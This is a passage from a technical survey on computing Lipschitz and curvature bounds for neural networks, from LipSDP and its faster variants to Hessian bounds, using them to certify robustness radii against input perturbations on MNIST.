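nonnegative for all possible values of Δx and the pᵢ. The bound on L is then √ρ. The expression is quadratic in the changes, so it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The entries of that matrix depend linearly on ρ and the multipliers. Minimizing ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), a type of problem that solvers can minimize globally. For a deep network, a single matrix has to cover the input and all hidden neurons, which is why the cost grows quickly with width and depth.

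Fazlyab and colleagues offer three versions. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of neurons. The last version is not a valid bound in general. It requires the difference between two neurons to obey the same slope condition as a single neuron, which can fail for two ReLUs. If the input of one rises from 0 to 1 and the input of the other from −1 to 0, the outputs change by 1 and 0. The input changes then differ by 0 and the output changes by 1, so the condition would require 1 × (0 − 1) ≥ 0, which is false. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, also mention a published counterexample and build only on the other two versions.

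This matters for the reported accuracy of LipSDP. Fazlyab and colleagues found that the version with all pairs gave values almost equal to a lower estimate of L, but a method that can return too small a value will sometimes look tight because of that error.

LipSDP-Neuron is valid but still treats the slopes of different neurons as independent. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x) it gives 2, no better than the product. LipSDP-Neuron also bounds L in the Euclidean norm. Fazlyab and colleagues multiply this bound by √n to cover ℓ∞ perturbations, and the converted bound can be loose even where the original is exact.

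### Cheaper versions

The large matrix in LipSDP is mostly zeros, because only neighbouring layers interact directly. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this sparsity to split the constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy.

Xu and Sivaranjani work through the network one layer at a time. They start with the identity matrix M₀ = I and compute

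Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ,

where Wᵢ holds the weights of layer i and Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix with the multipliers for its neurons. Each Mᵢ has only as many rows as the layer has neurons. If every Mᵢ has only positive eigenvalues, the bound on L is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W M⁻¹ Wᵀ, with W the output weights and M the last matrix in the sequence. For any given multipliers, this procedure is exactly equivalent to checking the large matrix.

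ECLipsE loses accuracy because it chooses the multipliers early. It picks Λᵢ by solving a small SDP that takes only the next layer's weights into account, so its bound can never be better than the optimum of LipSDP-Neuron. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no SDP and uses a single multiplier per layer, equal to 2 divided by the spectral norm of Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ. This keeps every eigenvalue of Mᵢ at or above the reciprocal of that norm, so the final bound cannot exceed the product of the layer norms.

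Xu and Sivaranjani report that their method is up to several thousand times faster than existing methods on deep networks, and that its bounds are very close to the existing ones or tighter. LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound at least as tight as theirs when solved to its optimum, so the tighter results must be in comparison with looser versions of LipSDP or with other methods.

LipLT, which Fazlyab and co-authors introduced in 2023, also avoids SDPs. Entesari and colleagues, who use it in their curvature bounds, describe it as an analytic method based on loop transformation, a technique from control theory. For the ReLU, the transformation amounts to writing max(0, z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The first half is linear, so the weight matrices on either side of it can be multiplied together before taking a norm. The second half has slopes of −½ and ½, so its Lipschitz constant is only ½. For two layers this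 gives

L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

The second term is half the product bound, and the first takes the misalignment of the layers fully into account. For layer k of a deeper network, repeating the split gives

Lₖ ≤ 2^{−(k−1)}‖Wₖ⋯W₁‖ + Σⱼ 2^{−(k−j)}‖Wₖ⋯Wⱼ₊₁‖ Lⱼ,

where j runs from 1 to k − 1 and L₁ = ‖W₁‖. The coefficients add up to 1, so this bound never exceeds the product either.

For max(0, 3x₁) + 3 max(0, x₂), the methods give the following values.

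| Method | Main computation | Bound on L |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One norm per layer | 9.49 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Closed formula per layer | 7.20 |
| LipLT | Norms of matrix products | 6.86 |
| LipSDP-Layer | SDP with one multiplier per layer | 6.44 |
| ECLipsE | One small SDP per layer | 4.24 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | One large SDP | 4.24 |

ECLipsE matches LipSDP-Neuron here because the network has only one hidden layer, so there are no later layers for ECLipsE to ignore. On large networks, computational demands still determine the choice of method. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as generally still much less scalable than the product.

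### Bounds inside a ball

A global bound has to cover every input, including ones that look nothing like an image. If the input stays within a distance r of x, many neurons cannot switch between active and inactive. The input to a first-layer neuron changes by at most r times the norm of its weight vector, and similar bounds for later layers follow from how much the preceding layer can change. If a ReLU's input at x is further from zero than the most it can change, its slope is fixed at 0 or 1 everywhere within distance r of x.

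In the first example, take x = (2, −1) and r = 0.5. Throughout the ball, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the gradient is (3, 0) and the local Lipschitz constant is 3. For a smooth activation such as tanh, restricting inputs to the ball narrows the range of slopes but does not reduce it to a single value.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the layer-by-layer method to local constants and general slope ranges. Two of its three variants solve small SDPs, and the faster one has fewer multipliers to choose. The third uses closed formulas, but these require adjusting the slope ranges, which can loosen the bound.

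By the chain rule, the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices with diagonal matrices of slopes between them. Bound propagation instead gives each undecided ReLU the interval from 0 to 1 as its slope. Working backwards from the output, the algorithm computes a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the product. The sum of the largest possible absolute values of the gradient's entries bounds its ℓ1 norm, the relevant norm for ℓ∞ perturbations. The interval also contains every slope that the generalized (Clarke) Jacobian allows at a kink, so the bound holds there too. In 2022 Shi and co-authors tightened the method by propagating linear limits instead of constant ones.

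Intervals do not capture how neurons depend on one another. For the earlier function max(0, x) − max(0, −x), with x = 0.2 and r = 0.5, both neurons are undecided and each contributes a slope between 0 and 1, so the interval for the total slope runs from 0 to 2. Splitting the ball at zero gives the exact slope. Only the first neuron is on in the right half and only the second in the left half, so the slope is 1 in both. Shi and co-authors use such splits, a technique called branch and bound, to tighten their results, but splitting on each additional neuron can double the number of cases.

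### How far the bounds lie from observed gradients

The gradient norm at any input is a lower bound on L, so L lies between the largest gradient norm that a search finds and an upper bound computed from the weights. Scaman and Virmaux measured the gap between these two bounds on small ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, trained to fit a synthetic function. With only two inputs, a grid search covers the input space well enough to come close to L.

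| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest gradient on the grid | Product ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

Almost all of the gap must come from the upper bounds, because between 4 and 10 layers the largest gradient grew less than threefold while the product grew almost 600-fold.

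For networks with more inputs, it is harder to tell whether the estimates are too high or the search missed larger gradients. On a 10-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the product was 4.5 million and SeqLip about 820,000, while the largest gradient norm found by simulated annealing, a randomized search, was 108. The search probably missed larger gradients, since on the 10-layer network with two inputs it had found only 5.77, a third of the value from the grid.

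For AlexNet, the product was 36 million and SeqLip was 5.5 million, with no lower estimate for comparison. The SeqLip values for the large networks are approximations, not proven bounds, because the algorithm kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer and searched greedily for the worst slopes. Scaman and Virmaux left open how close the bounds for such networks are to L.

For networks with random weights, theory gives an answer. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied networks with n inputs, D hidden layers of N neurons and a single output. The weights follow a variant of He initialization, a common starting point for training, in which the variance of the hidden weights is 2/N. Without biases, and for sufficiently wide layers, they proved that with high probability L is within a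 constant factor of

√(n ln(eD)).

The dependence on depth is very weak. The factor √ln(eD) is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. The product bound for the same networks grows exponentially with depth, because a square random matrix with this variance has a spectral norm of about 2.83. Each additional hidden layer therefore nearly triples the product, while L hardly changes.

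For these networks, Dirksen and colleagues show that the gradient norm at any fixed input gives a lower bound on L that matches the upper bound up to a factor logarithmic in the depth. The same is true when perturbations are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, where L is larger by a factor of √n.

Adding biases makes the upper bound less precise. For common bias distributions it becomes a multiple of √n(√D + √ln N), while the lower bound stays the same.

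These results may not carry over to trained networks, because training changes the weights in ways the theorem does not cover. The theorem also requires the layer width N to be at least a constant multiple of nD⁶ ln(eD), which for CIFAR-10 images and ten hidden layers is a constant multiple of ten billion neurons per layer. The results do prove that a product bound can be too large by a factor that grows exponentially with depth, even when the search has not missed a steep gradient.

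### Why self-attention has no global bound

The global bounds above require every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant, so they do not apply to transformers, whose standard self-attention layers have none. A self-attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weight of one token in another's average is proportional to the exponential of a product of the two.

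Three tokens that are single numbers are enough to see the problem. Let their values be t, R and −R, and set all the layer's weights to 1. The output for the first token is

(t e^{t²} + R e^{tR} − R e^{−tR}) / (e^{t²} + e^{tR} + e^{−tR}).

At t = 0 the three tokens receive equal weight and the output is 0. The derivative of the output with respect to t is (1 + 2R²)/3. A slight increase in t shifts weight from −R to R, and the further apart these values are, the more the average moves. The derivative is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, so no finite constant bounds it for all inputs.

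Luo and colleagues credit the general result to Kim and co-authors (2021) and justify it by noting that known upper bounds grow with the input. That alone would not prove the result, since an upper bound can grow while the true constant stays finite.

The constant is finite if the inputs lie in a bounded set. Luo and colleagues collect three bounds for this case. For inputs of norm at most R, a bound by Hu and co-authors (2024) grows with R² and with the square of the number of tokens. One by Castin and co-authors (2024) also grows with R² for large R, but only with the square root of the number of tokens. For R = 14.1, which is just large enough to include the input with tokens 0, 10 and −10, Hu's bound is 4,800 and Castin's is about 1,250.

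The third bound (Yudin et al., 2025) uses the attention weights that the layer computes. At the input (0, 10, −10) it gives 134, twice the slope of 67 found above. This value is valid only at that input, so bounding the local Lipschitz constant would require the maximum of the bound over the ball. The part of the bound that grows with the input also contains the derivative of the attention weights, which approaches zero when nearly all of each token's attention weight is on a single token. An attention layer can therefore have a small gradient at a large input and still be very steep at another input of the same size.

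## Computing an upper bound on the Hessian

An algorithm can also compute a curvature bound β from the weights if the activation function has a bounded second derivative. The calculation uses Lipschitz bounds for parts of the network and squares some of them, so β loosens with depth even faster than the bounds on L do.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Take a score difference h(x) = v · σ(Wx), where W holds the weights of the hidden layer, σ is the activation function and v is the difference between the output weights of the two classes. (Biases only shift the input to each neuron and do not affect the bound.) The gradient is Wᵀ(v ⊙ σ′(Wx)), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Differentiating again gives the Hessian

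H(x) = Wᵀ diag(v ⊙ σ″(Wx)) W.

The matrix in the middle is diagonal and is the only part that depends on x. It has one entry per neuron, the neuron's output weight times the second derivative of its activation. The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, so

‖H(x)‖ ≤ max|v| · max|σ″| · ‖W‖².

For a tanh network with ‖W‖ = 2 and a largest output weight of 0.5, the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.77 × 4, or about 1.54.

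Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the limits for three common activation functions.

| Activation function | Largest slope | Range of the second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.096 to 0.096 |
| tanh | 1 | −0.770 to 0.770 |
| Softplus, ln(1 + e^z) | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |

A tanh network can be rewritten as a sigmoid network by doubling W and v and subtracting a constant, because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid. The doubling multiplies max|v| · ‖W‖² by 8, which exactly offsets the sigmoid's smaller second derivative. The small values for the sigmoid therefore do not mean that sigmoid networks have less curvature.

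The bound is loose if the neuron with the largest output weight is not the one whose input changes fastest. For example, tanh(3x₁) + 3 tanh(x₂) has ‖W‖ = 3 and max|v| = 3, so the bound is 20.8. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 9σ″(3x₁) and 3σ″(x₂), so its norm never exceeds 6.93.

For networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi avoid this loss by keeping the whole matrix product. They set every entry of the diagonal matrix to its largest possible value and use the largest eigenvalue of the resulting product as the upper limit. The smallest possible values and the smallest eigenvalue give the lower limit. In the example, this gives the exact limits of 6.93 and −6.93. The limits can still be loose, because the neurons may not all reach their extremes at the same input. For example, the method gives an upper limit of 1.54 for the second derivative of tanh(x) + tanh(−x), which is zero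 everywhere.

### The Hessian of a deep network

A deeper network has one such term for each hidden layer. Suppose that it has K weight matrices. Let zₖ be the inputs to the neurons of hidden layer k, Bₖ the Jacobian of zₖ with respect to x, and fₖ the derivatives of h with respect to the outputs of those neurons. Singla and Feizi proved that

H(x) = Σₖ Bₖᵀ diag(fₖ ⊙ σ″(zₖ)) Bₖ,

where k runs from 1 to K − 1. A neuron contributes a lot to the Hessian if its input responds strongly to x, its activation function bends sharply at its current input, and h depends strongly on its output. The response to x counts twice because Bₖ appears on both sides.

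To turn this formula into a bound, let s₁ be the largest slope of the activation function and s₂ its largest second derivative in absolute value. Then, for every x,

‖H(x)‖ ≤ s₂ Σₖ rₖ² Sₖ.

The number rₖ is an upper bound on the norm of Bₖ. It starts at r₁ = ‖W₁‖ and continues with rₖ = s₁‖Wₖ‖rₖ₋₁, so it is the product bound for the first k layers.

The number Sₖ is an upper bound on the entries of fₖ. For the last hidden layer, it is max|v|. For an earlier layer, the algorithm replaces all later weights with their absolute values, multiplies the resulting matrices, includes a factor of s₁ for each activation layer in between, and takes the largest entry of the product.

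Both numbers can be much too large. rₖ is as loose as the product bound, and the formula squares it. Sₖ does not account for cancellation between positive and negative weights. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, a sum of terms of equal size and random sign is typically about 32 times smaller than the sum of their absolute values.

### Composing functions

Entesari and colleagues derived a rule for any two functions with Lipschitz Jacobians. Let F(x) = f(u(x)), where u is the inner function, such as the first few layers, and f is the outer one. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of F at x is Df(u(x)) Du(x). Subtracting the Jacobian at y, and adding and subtracting Df(u(x)) Du(y), gives

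DF(x) − DF(y) = Df(u(x)) [Du(x) − Du(y)] + [Df(u(x)) − Df(u(y))] Du(y).

In the first term, Df has norm at most L_f, and the bracket is at most β_u‖x − y‖. In the second, the points u(x) and u(y) are at most L_u‖x − y‖ apart, so the bracket is at most β_f L_u‖x − y‖. The factor Du(y) contributes another L_u. Therefore

β_F ≤ β_f L_u² + L_f β_u.

The square has the same origin as in one dimension, where replacing x with 2x doubles a function's slope but quadruples its second derivative.

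For tanh(tanh(x)), both functions have L = 1 and β = 0.77, so the rule gives 1.54. The true maximum is about 1.04. The second derivative of the composition could reach 1.54 only if each tanh attained its largest slope and its largest second derivative at once, but the second derivative of tanh is zero where its slope is largest.

Bounding a whole network means applying the rule repeatedly, each time with the next layer as the outer function. For a layer σ(Wx), Entesari and colleagues bound the curvature by s₂ times ‖W‖ times the length of the longest row of W. This is at most s₂‖W‖², because no row is longer than ‖W‖. They also give a tighter version that multiplies each row by its own length before taking the norm. Their method handles residual and convolutional layers directly, whereas Singla and Feizi's would require writing each convolution as a very large matrix.

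Neither method always gives the smaller bound. For tanh(3x₁) + 3 tanh(x₂), the composition rule gives 21.9, slightly more than Singla and Feizi's general bound of 20.8. On a six-layer network trained on MNIST with a curvature penalty, Entesari and colleagues obtained larger certified radii with their own bound.

### How depth affects the bound

Suppose that every layer has Lipschitz constant 2 and curvature bound c. For two layers, the rule gives a curvature bound of c × 2² + 2c = 6c. The first two layers together have Lipschitz constant 4, so the curvature bound for three layers is c × 4² + 2 × 6c = 28c. The first three together have Lipschitz constant 8, so the bound for four is c × 8² + 2 × 28c = 120c. At ten layers the curvature bound is about 524,000c, while the Lipschitz bound is only 1,024.

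If every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, the same calculation gives c, 2c, 3c and 4c, and the bound is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds that similarly add up over the layers for networks in control systems. Limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant therefore controls the curvature of a deep network more than an equal limit on the activation's second derivative, because the second derivative enters each term only once.

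The Hessian itself can grow rapidly with depth, so an upper bound that does so is not always an overestimate. For example, take a function that equals 2x for x ≥ 0, 2x + ½cx² between −2/c and 0, and a constant below −2/c. Its slope is at most 2 and changes at a rate of at most c. If the function is applied one, two, three or four times in succession, the second derivative just below zero is c, 6c, 28c or 120c, respectively. In a wide network, curvature this large also requires the layers to stretch the same directions, which they rarely do.

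Singla and Feizi compared their bounds with measured curvature in MNIST networks that had 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and were trained on adversarial images without a curvature penalty. To measure curvature, they grouped the test images by true class and runner-up class. They took the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any image in each group of at least 100, then averaged these values over the groups. The table counts each weight matrix as a layer.

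| Activation | Layers | Measured curvature | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 171 |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 3,949 |
| tanh | 2 | 12.8 | 108 | 8 |
| tanh | 3 | 134 | 17,768 | 133 |
| tanh | 4 | 914 | 37.1 million | 40,657 |

The measured values cover only the test images, so the true maxima are probably higher, which may explain part of the gap. A figure caption in the same paper gives the ratio for a four-layer network as 15,418, so that ratio is uncertain by a factor of about four. Even so, a bound of 343,582 is practically useless. If the gradient at x has length 1, the guarantee on its direction holds only within a distance of 0.000003 from x.

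The bounds were much tighter for networks whose training penalized the bound. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the ratios for the sigmoid networks were 1.9, 4.4 and 6.1. The measured curvature also fell, to between 1.7 and 2.8.

### Anchoring the bound at one input

Restricting the input to a ball around x narrows the range of σ″ for each neuron. This tightened Singla and Feizi's bounds for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they inserted local limits on the slopes and second derivatives into the general formula but found no significant improvement.

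Entesari and colleagues instead fix one of the two inputs at x. The composition rule then becomes

β_F(x) ≤ ‖Du(x)‖ · β_f(u(x)) · L_u(x) + L_f β_u(x),

where the argument marks an anchored constant. The important change is that ‖Du(x)‖ replaces one of the two factors L_u. This is the norm of the Jacobian at a known input, which can be computed exactly, so it has none of the slack that the product bound accumulates with depth. The other factor still needs a bound, but an anchored one suffices.

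For tanh(tanh(x)) at x = 2, the slope of the inner function is 0.071 and its anchored Lipschitz constant is 0.582. The first term is at most 0.071 × 0.77 × 0.582, or about 0.03. The second term is the anchored curvature of tanh at 2, about 0.50. Their sum, 0.53, is about a third of the global bound of 1.54 and close to the exact anchored constant of 0.50.

Entesari and colleagues tested anchoring on fully connected MNIST networks of several depths and found that it significantly improved both the Lipschitz and the curvature bounds, averaged over the test images. An anchored bound must be recomputed for each input, unlike a global bound.

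### ReLU, softplus and ELU

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero wherever it exists, so sampling it cannot detect a kink. For example, the slope of h(x) = max(0, 10(x − 0.1)) is 0 below x = 0.1 and 10 above it. Randomly sampled inputs will practically never fall exactly on the kink, so every sampled Hessian will be zero, however many samples are taken. Integrating the Hessian from 0 to 0.2 gives no change in the slope, but the slope actually changes by 10. Comparing the gradients at two inputs on opposite sides of the kink detects the jump.

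Softplus replaces the ReLU's kink at z = 0 with a smooth bend. The version with sharpness k is ln(1 + e^{kz})/k. Its second derivative is at most k/4, and it exceeds the ReLU by at most ln(2)/k, at z = 0. These bounds are 0.25 and 0.69 for k = 1, and 25 and 0.007 for k = 100. The slope rises from 0 to 1 for every k, so a narrower bend requires a larger maximum second derivative.

Every term in the deep Hessian has exactly one factor of σ″, and the largest slope of softplus is 1 for every sharpness k. The curvature bound for the whole network is therefore proportional to k.

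Sampling Hessians can also be misleading for a sharp softplus. With k = 100, the second derivative is 25 at z = 0 but only 0.0045 at z = 0.1, so Hessians sampled at a typical input could be tiny even though the gradient changes abruptly nearby. A bound computed from the weights accounts for this abrupt change wherever it occurs.

The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals z for z ≥ 0 and α(e^z − 1) for z < 0. With the usual setting α = 1, the slope is continuous at zero, but the second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 and does not exist there. Entesari and colleagues point out that their rule covers the ELU because it needs only a Lipschitz gradient, and here β = 1 is valid. They write the function with a general α, but for any other value the slope jumps from α to 1 at zero, so no finite β exists.

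A finite bound is also possible for a ReLU network if the function is changed first, for example by averaging a classifier's decision (1 for one class, 0 for the other) over Gaussian noise added to the input. Singla and Feizi proved that if the noise has standard deviation s in every coordinate, the averaged function has curvature at most 1/s², whatever the network. The best possible bound is about 0.48/s², which is attained at an input x when the decision switches at distance s on either side of x. The bound applies to the averaged classifier and does not limit the curvature of the original.

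For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi also bound each ReLU above and below by quadratic functions over the range of inputs the neuron can receive. For the range −1 to 1, for example, (z + 1)²/4 is an upper bound and ½z(z + 1) is a lower bound. Combining these bounds gives a quadratic lower bound on the score difference, which is enough to compute a certificate without a β for the network itself.

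### Tighter and higher-order bounds

Most of the slack in these bounds comes from multiplying worst cases that cannot occur together. *Convex Equilibrium Potentials for Monge–Ampère* (2026) avoids one such product for equilibrium networks, in which a layer's output feeds back into the layer until it stops changing. A single softplus neuron with feedback weight q < 1 has an output z that solves z = σ(qz + x). Differentiating this equation twice gives

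z″ = σ″/(1 − qσ′)³.

Bounding σ″ and σ′ separately by their largest values gives ¼(1 − q)⁻³, which is 250 for q = 0.9. But softplus satisfies σ″ = σ′(1 − σ′), so a neuron whose slope is close to 1 has almost no curvature. Since 1 − σ′ is at most 1 − qσ′, one factor of 1 − qσ′ cancels, and the bound becomes (1 − q)⁻², or 100 for the same q. The true maximum is about 15.6. *Convex Equilibrium Potentials for Monge–Ampère* proves a bound with this exponent for whole networks and shows that no smaller exponent is possible, though its constant may not be optimal.

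Another approach is to bound how fast the Hessian changes. If γ is a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, then the curvature within distance r of x is at most ‖H(x)‖ + γr. For tanh, γ = 2 is valid everywhere, and the second derivative at x = 2 has size 0.136. Within 0.1 of that point, the curvature is therefore at most 0.34, less than half the global bound of 0.77.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe their algorithm for γ as the first tractable one for neural networks. With it they bound the output from above:

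h(x + δ) ≤ h(x) + ∇h(x) · δ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ + γ‖δ‖³/6.

Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of H(x), or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. They show that replacing the Hessian term with ½λr² gives a bound at least as good as the one with ½βr² for every distance r up to 3(β − λ)/γ. For tanh at x = 2, this limit is 1.15.

The higher-order bound γ grows even faster with depth, because Entesari and Fazlyab's rule for it contains the cube of the inner function's Lipschitz constant. If each layer has Lipschitz constant 2, the leading term of γ grows eightfold with each layer, compared with fourfold for β and twofold for L.

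### Attention and normalization

Self-attention has no global curvature bound, just as it has no global Lipschitz constant. In the earlier example with tokens t, R and −R, the steepest slope of the first output grows with R², and the second derivative reaches about 0.35R³ when t is close to 0.9/R. This is about 350 for R = 10 and 350,000 for R = 100.

The exponential weighting alone does not make the curvature unbounded. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) proves that the second derivatives of one expression built from attention weights stay bounded for all attention scores. But the scores are products of tokens, so when t changes, the scores in the example change at a rate proportional to R. The chain rule squares this rate, and the weights then multiply values of size R, which adds a third factor of R. A curvature bound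 for a transformer therefore has to restrict the inputs to a bounded set.

The transformer Hessians that *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) bounds contain derivatives with respect to the weights, not the input.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) gives an input-curvature constant for the other half of a transformer block, where normalization precedes a small feed-forward network. The constant depends only on the spectral norms of three weight matrices and the scale of the normalization.

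The normalization step divides a vector by its root mean square, after adding a small number ε under the root to avoid division by zero. In one dimension, the second derivative of this step reaches 0.86/ε near zero, which is 860,000 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁶. A bound that covers every input has to include this region, even if the vectors in a trained model stay far from it.

For attention, Khemais derives only a first-order bound, which limits how strongly the output of one attention head responds to a change in one token. The bound is valid only at the values that occur for a given input. It held at all twelve places tested in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Khemais did not verify a bound for several layers in sequence and expects such a bound to be loose.

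## Certified radii from Lipschitz and curvature bounds

A bound on L or β limits how fast the margin can shrink as the input moves, so the margin at an input gives a certified radius around it.

### Radii from a Lipschitz constant

Let h be the predicted class's score minus one competitor's score, let m be its value at x, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of h. Then

h(x + δ) ≥ m − L‖δ‖,

so the predicted class stays ahead of that competitor for every δ shorter than m/L. With several competitors, the certified radius is the smallest of these ratios. One of the two inputs is always x, so an anchored constant is enough, and Entesari and colleagues state the radius in that form.

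Some methods bound the Lipschitz constant L of the whole score vector instead of the constants of the differences. A perturbation of length r can move the score vector by a Euclidean distance of up to Lr. The gap between the top score and a competitor's shrinks most when the top score falls by Lr/√2 and the competitor's rises by the same amount, which reduces the gap by √2Lr. The certified radius is therefore m/(√2L), where m is the gap between the top two scores. Brau and colleagues also generalize this result to other norms. For ℓ∞, the factor is 2 instead of √2, because both scores can move by the full Lr.

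In the small classifier with scores 3x₁ and −4x₂, the margin at (1, 0.5) is 5 and the score vector has Lipschitz constant 4, which gives a certified radius of 5/(4√2), about 0.88. The difference of the two scores has Lipschitz constant 5, which gives a radius of 5/5 = 1, the true distance to the boundary.

A global L can make the radius far too small. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. The sharp transitions determine its global constant, even for inputs that are far from any transition. Their theorem uses a local constant instead. Let L(R) be the largest dual norm of the gradient of h in the ball of radius R around x. The prediction then cannot change within the smaller of

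R and m/L(R).

The limit R is necessary because L(R) bounds the gradient only inside the ball. A larger ball raises this limit, but it can also contain steeper points, which lowers m/L(R). The theorem allows any R, so the best choice is usually the one where R = m/L(R).

For a network with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko bound L(R) by giving each neuron the most extreme slope it can reach in the ball. In their experiments, the constants were up to 8 times smaller than global bounds in the style of Szegedy and colleagues. Part of that gain comes from bounding the score difference directly, whereas the global approach bounds each score separately and adds the results. The same technique works for deeper networks in principle, but almost every path through the network must be handled separately, so the amount of computation grows quickly.

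### Radii from a curvature bound

If the gradient of h at x has length g and β bounds its curvature, the output at distance r is at least

m − gr − ½βr².

This stays positive until r reaches

(−g + √(g² + 2βm))/β.

Entesari and colleagues give this closed form and again take the smallest value over all competitors as the certified radius. As β approaches zero, the radius approaches m/g, the exact distance for a linear function. An earlier theorem by Mustafa and colleagues uses g + ½βR instead of L(R) and gives the same formula when R = m/(g + ½βR).

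The following radii are for m = 2, g = 1 and L = 3.

| β | First-order radius | Second-order radius | Using both bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The second-order radius is larger if the lower bound on h is still positive at distance m/L. This is the case when

β < 2L(L − g)/m,

which is 6 in the example. A second-order certificate is therefore most useful when the gradient at x is much smaller than L and the margin is small. If m were 0.5 instead of 2, the threshold would be 24, and even β = 10 would give a radius of 0.23, compared with 0.17 from L. For large margins, the first-order radius grows in proportion to m but the second-order radius only in proportion to √m, so the first-order radius eventually wins.

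The last column combines both bounds. At distance t from x, the gradient norm is at most g + βt and also at most L. With β = 10, the first limit reaches L = 3 at t = 0.2, by which point h can have fallen by at most 0.4. The remaining margin of 1.6 lasts for at least another 1.6/3 = 0.53, giving a total radius of 0.73, which is more than either bound certifies alone.

### Finding the closest adversarial example

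The second-order radius assumes that the gradient deteriorates as fast as β allows in every direction. Singla and Feizi instead search the actual function for the closest point where the predicted class ties with a chosen competitor. That point minimizes ½‖y − x‖² among all inputs y with h(y) = 0. Searching along this boundary directly is hard because it can bend in many ways, so they solve a related problem, the dual. They choose a number η and minimize

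½‖y − x‖² + ηh(y)

over all inputs y. The second term is zero on the boundary, so the minimum cannot be larger than half the squared distance to the closest boundary point. Every η therefore gives a lower bound on that distance, as long as the algorithm finds the true minimum.

A curvature bound ensures that a gradient-based search can find the global minimum of the expression when η is small enough. The Hessian of the expression is I + ηH(y), where I is the identity matrix. If the eigenvalues of H lie between −β and β, then for η ≥ 0 the eigenvalues of I + ηH are at least 1 − ηβ, so none are negative when η is at most 1/β. The expression is then convex, so every local minimum is a global one.

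When η is zero, the minimum is at x itself. As η increases, the minimizing point moves away from x and h falls. If the point reaches the boundary while η is still at most 1/β, it is provably the closest boundary point to x, because any closer one would give the expression a value below its minimum. If η reaches 1/β first, the distance travelled is still a valid certified radius against that competitor, but the true distance to the boundary may be larger.

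The curvature bound determines how often the method proves an exact distance. At the minimizing point y, the gradient of the expression is zero, so y − x = −η∇h(y). If ∇h(y) has length G, then y is at distance ηG from x. Since η is at most 1/β, the method can identify the closest boundary point only if that point lies within G/β of x. An unnecessarily large β shrinks this range.

Singla and Feizi tested the method on MNIST with sigmoid networks that had 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. They trained each network with and without a penalty on the curvature bound. The table gives the share of test inputs for which the method found the provably closest boundary point.

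| Layers | Accuracy, no penalty | Exact distance, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | Exact distance, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.77% | 2.24% | 98.30% | 44.17% |
| 3 | 98.52% | 0.12% | 97.60% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 98.22% | 0.01% | 95.24% | 19.53% |

By default, they considered only the boundary with the runner-up class. Another class's boundary may be nearer, so these points are not always the closest adversarial examples across all classes. Their certified accuracies also consider only the runner-up class.

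### Certified accuracy on MNIST

Singla and Feizi compared their method with two training methods that they describe as based on interval bounds. Interval-based training tracks the range of values each neuron can take when the input varies, and trains the network to classify correctly over the whole range. Singla and Feizi trained their own networks with softplus activations, a curvature penalty and adversarial training. They reported the following results at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The interval-based result for each depth is the best certified result among the interval-based networks of that depth.

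| Layers | Accuracy, curvature | Certified, curvature | Accuracy, intervals | Certified, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

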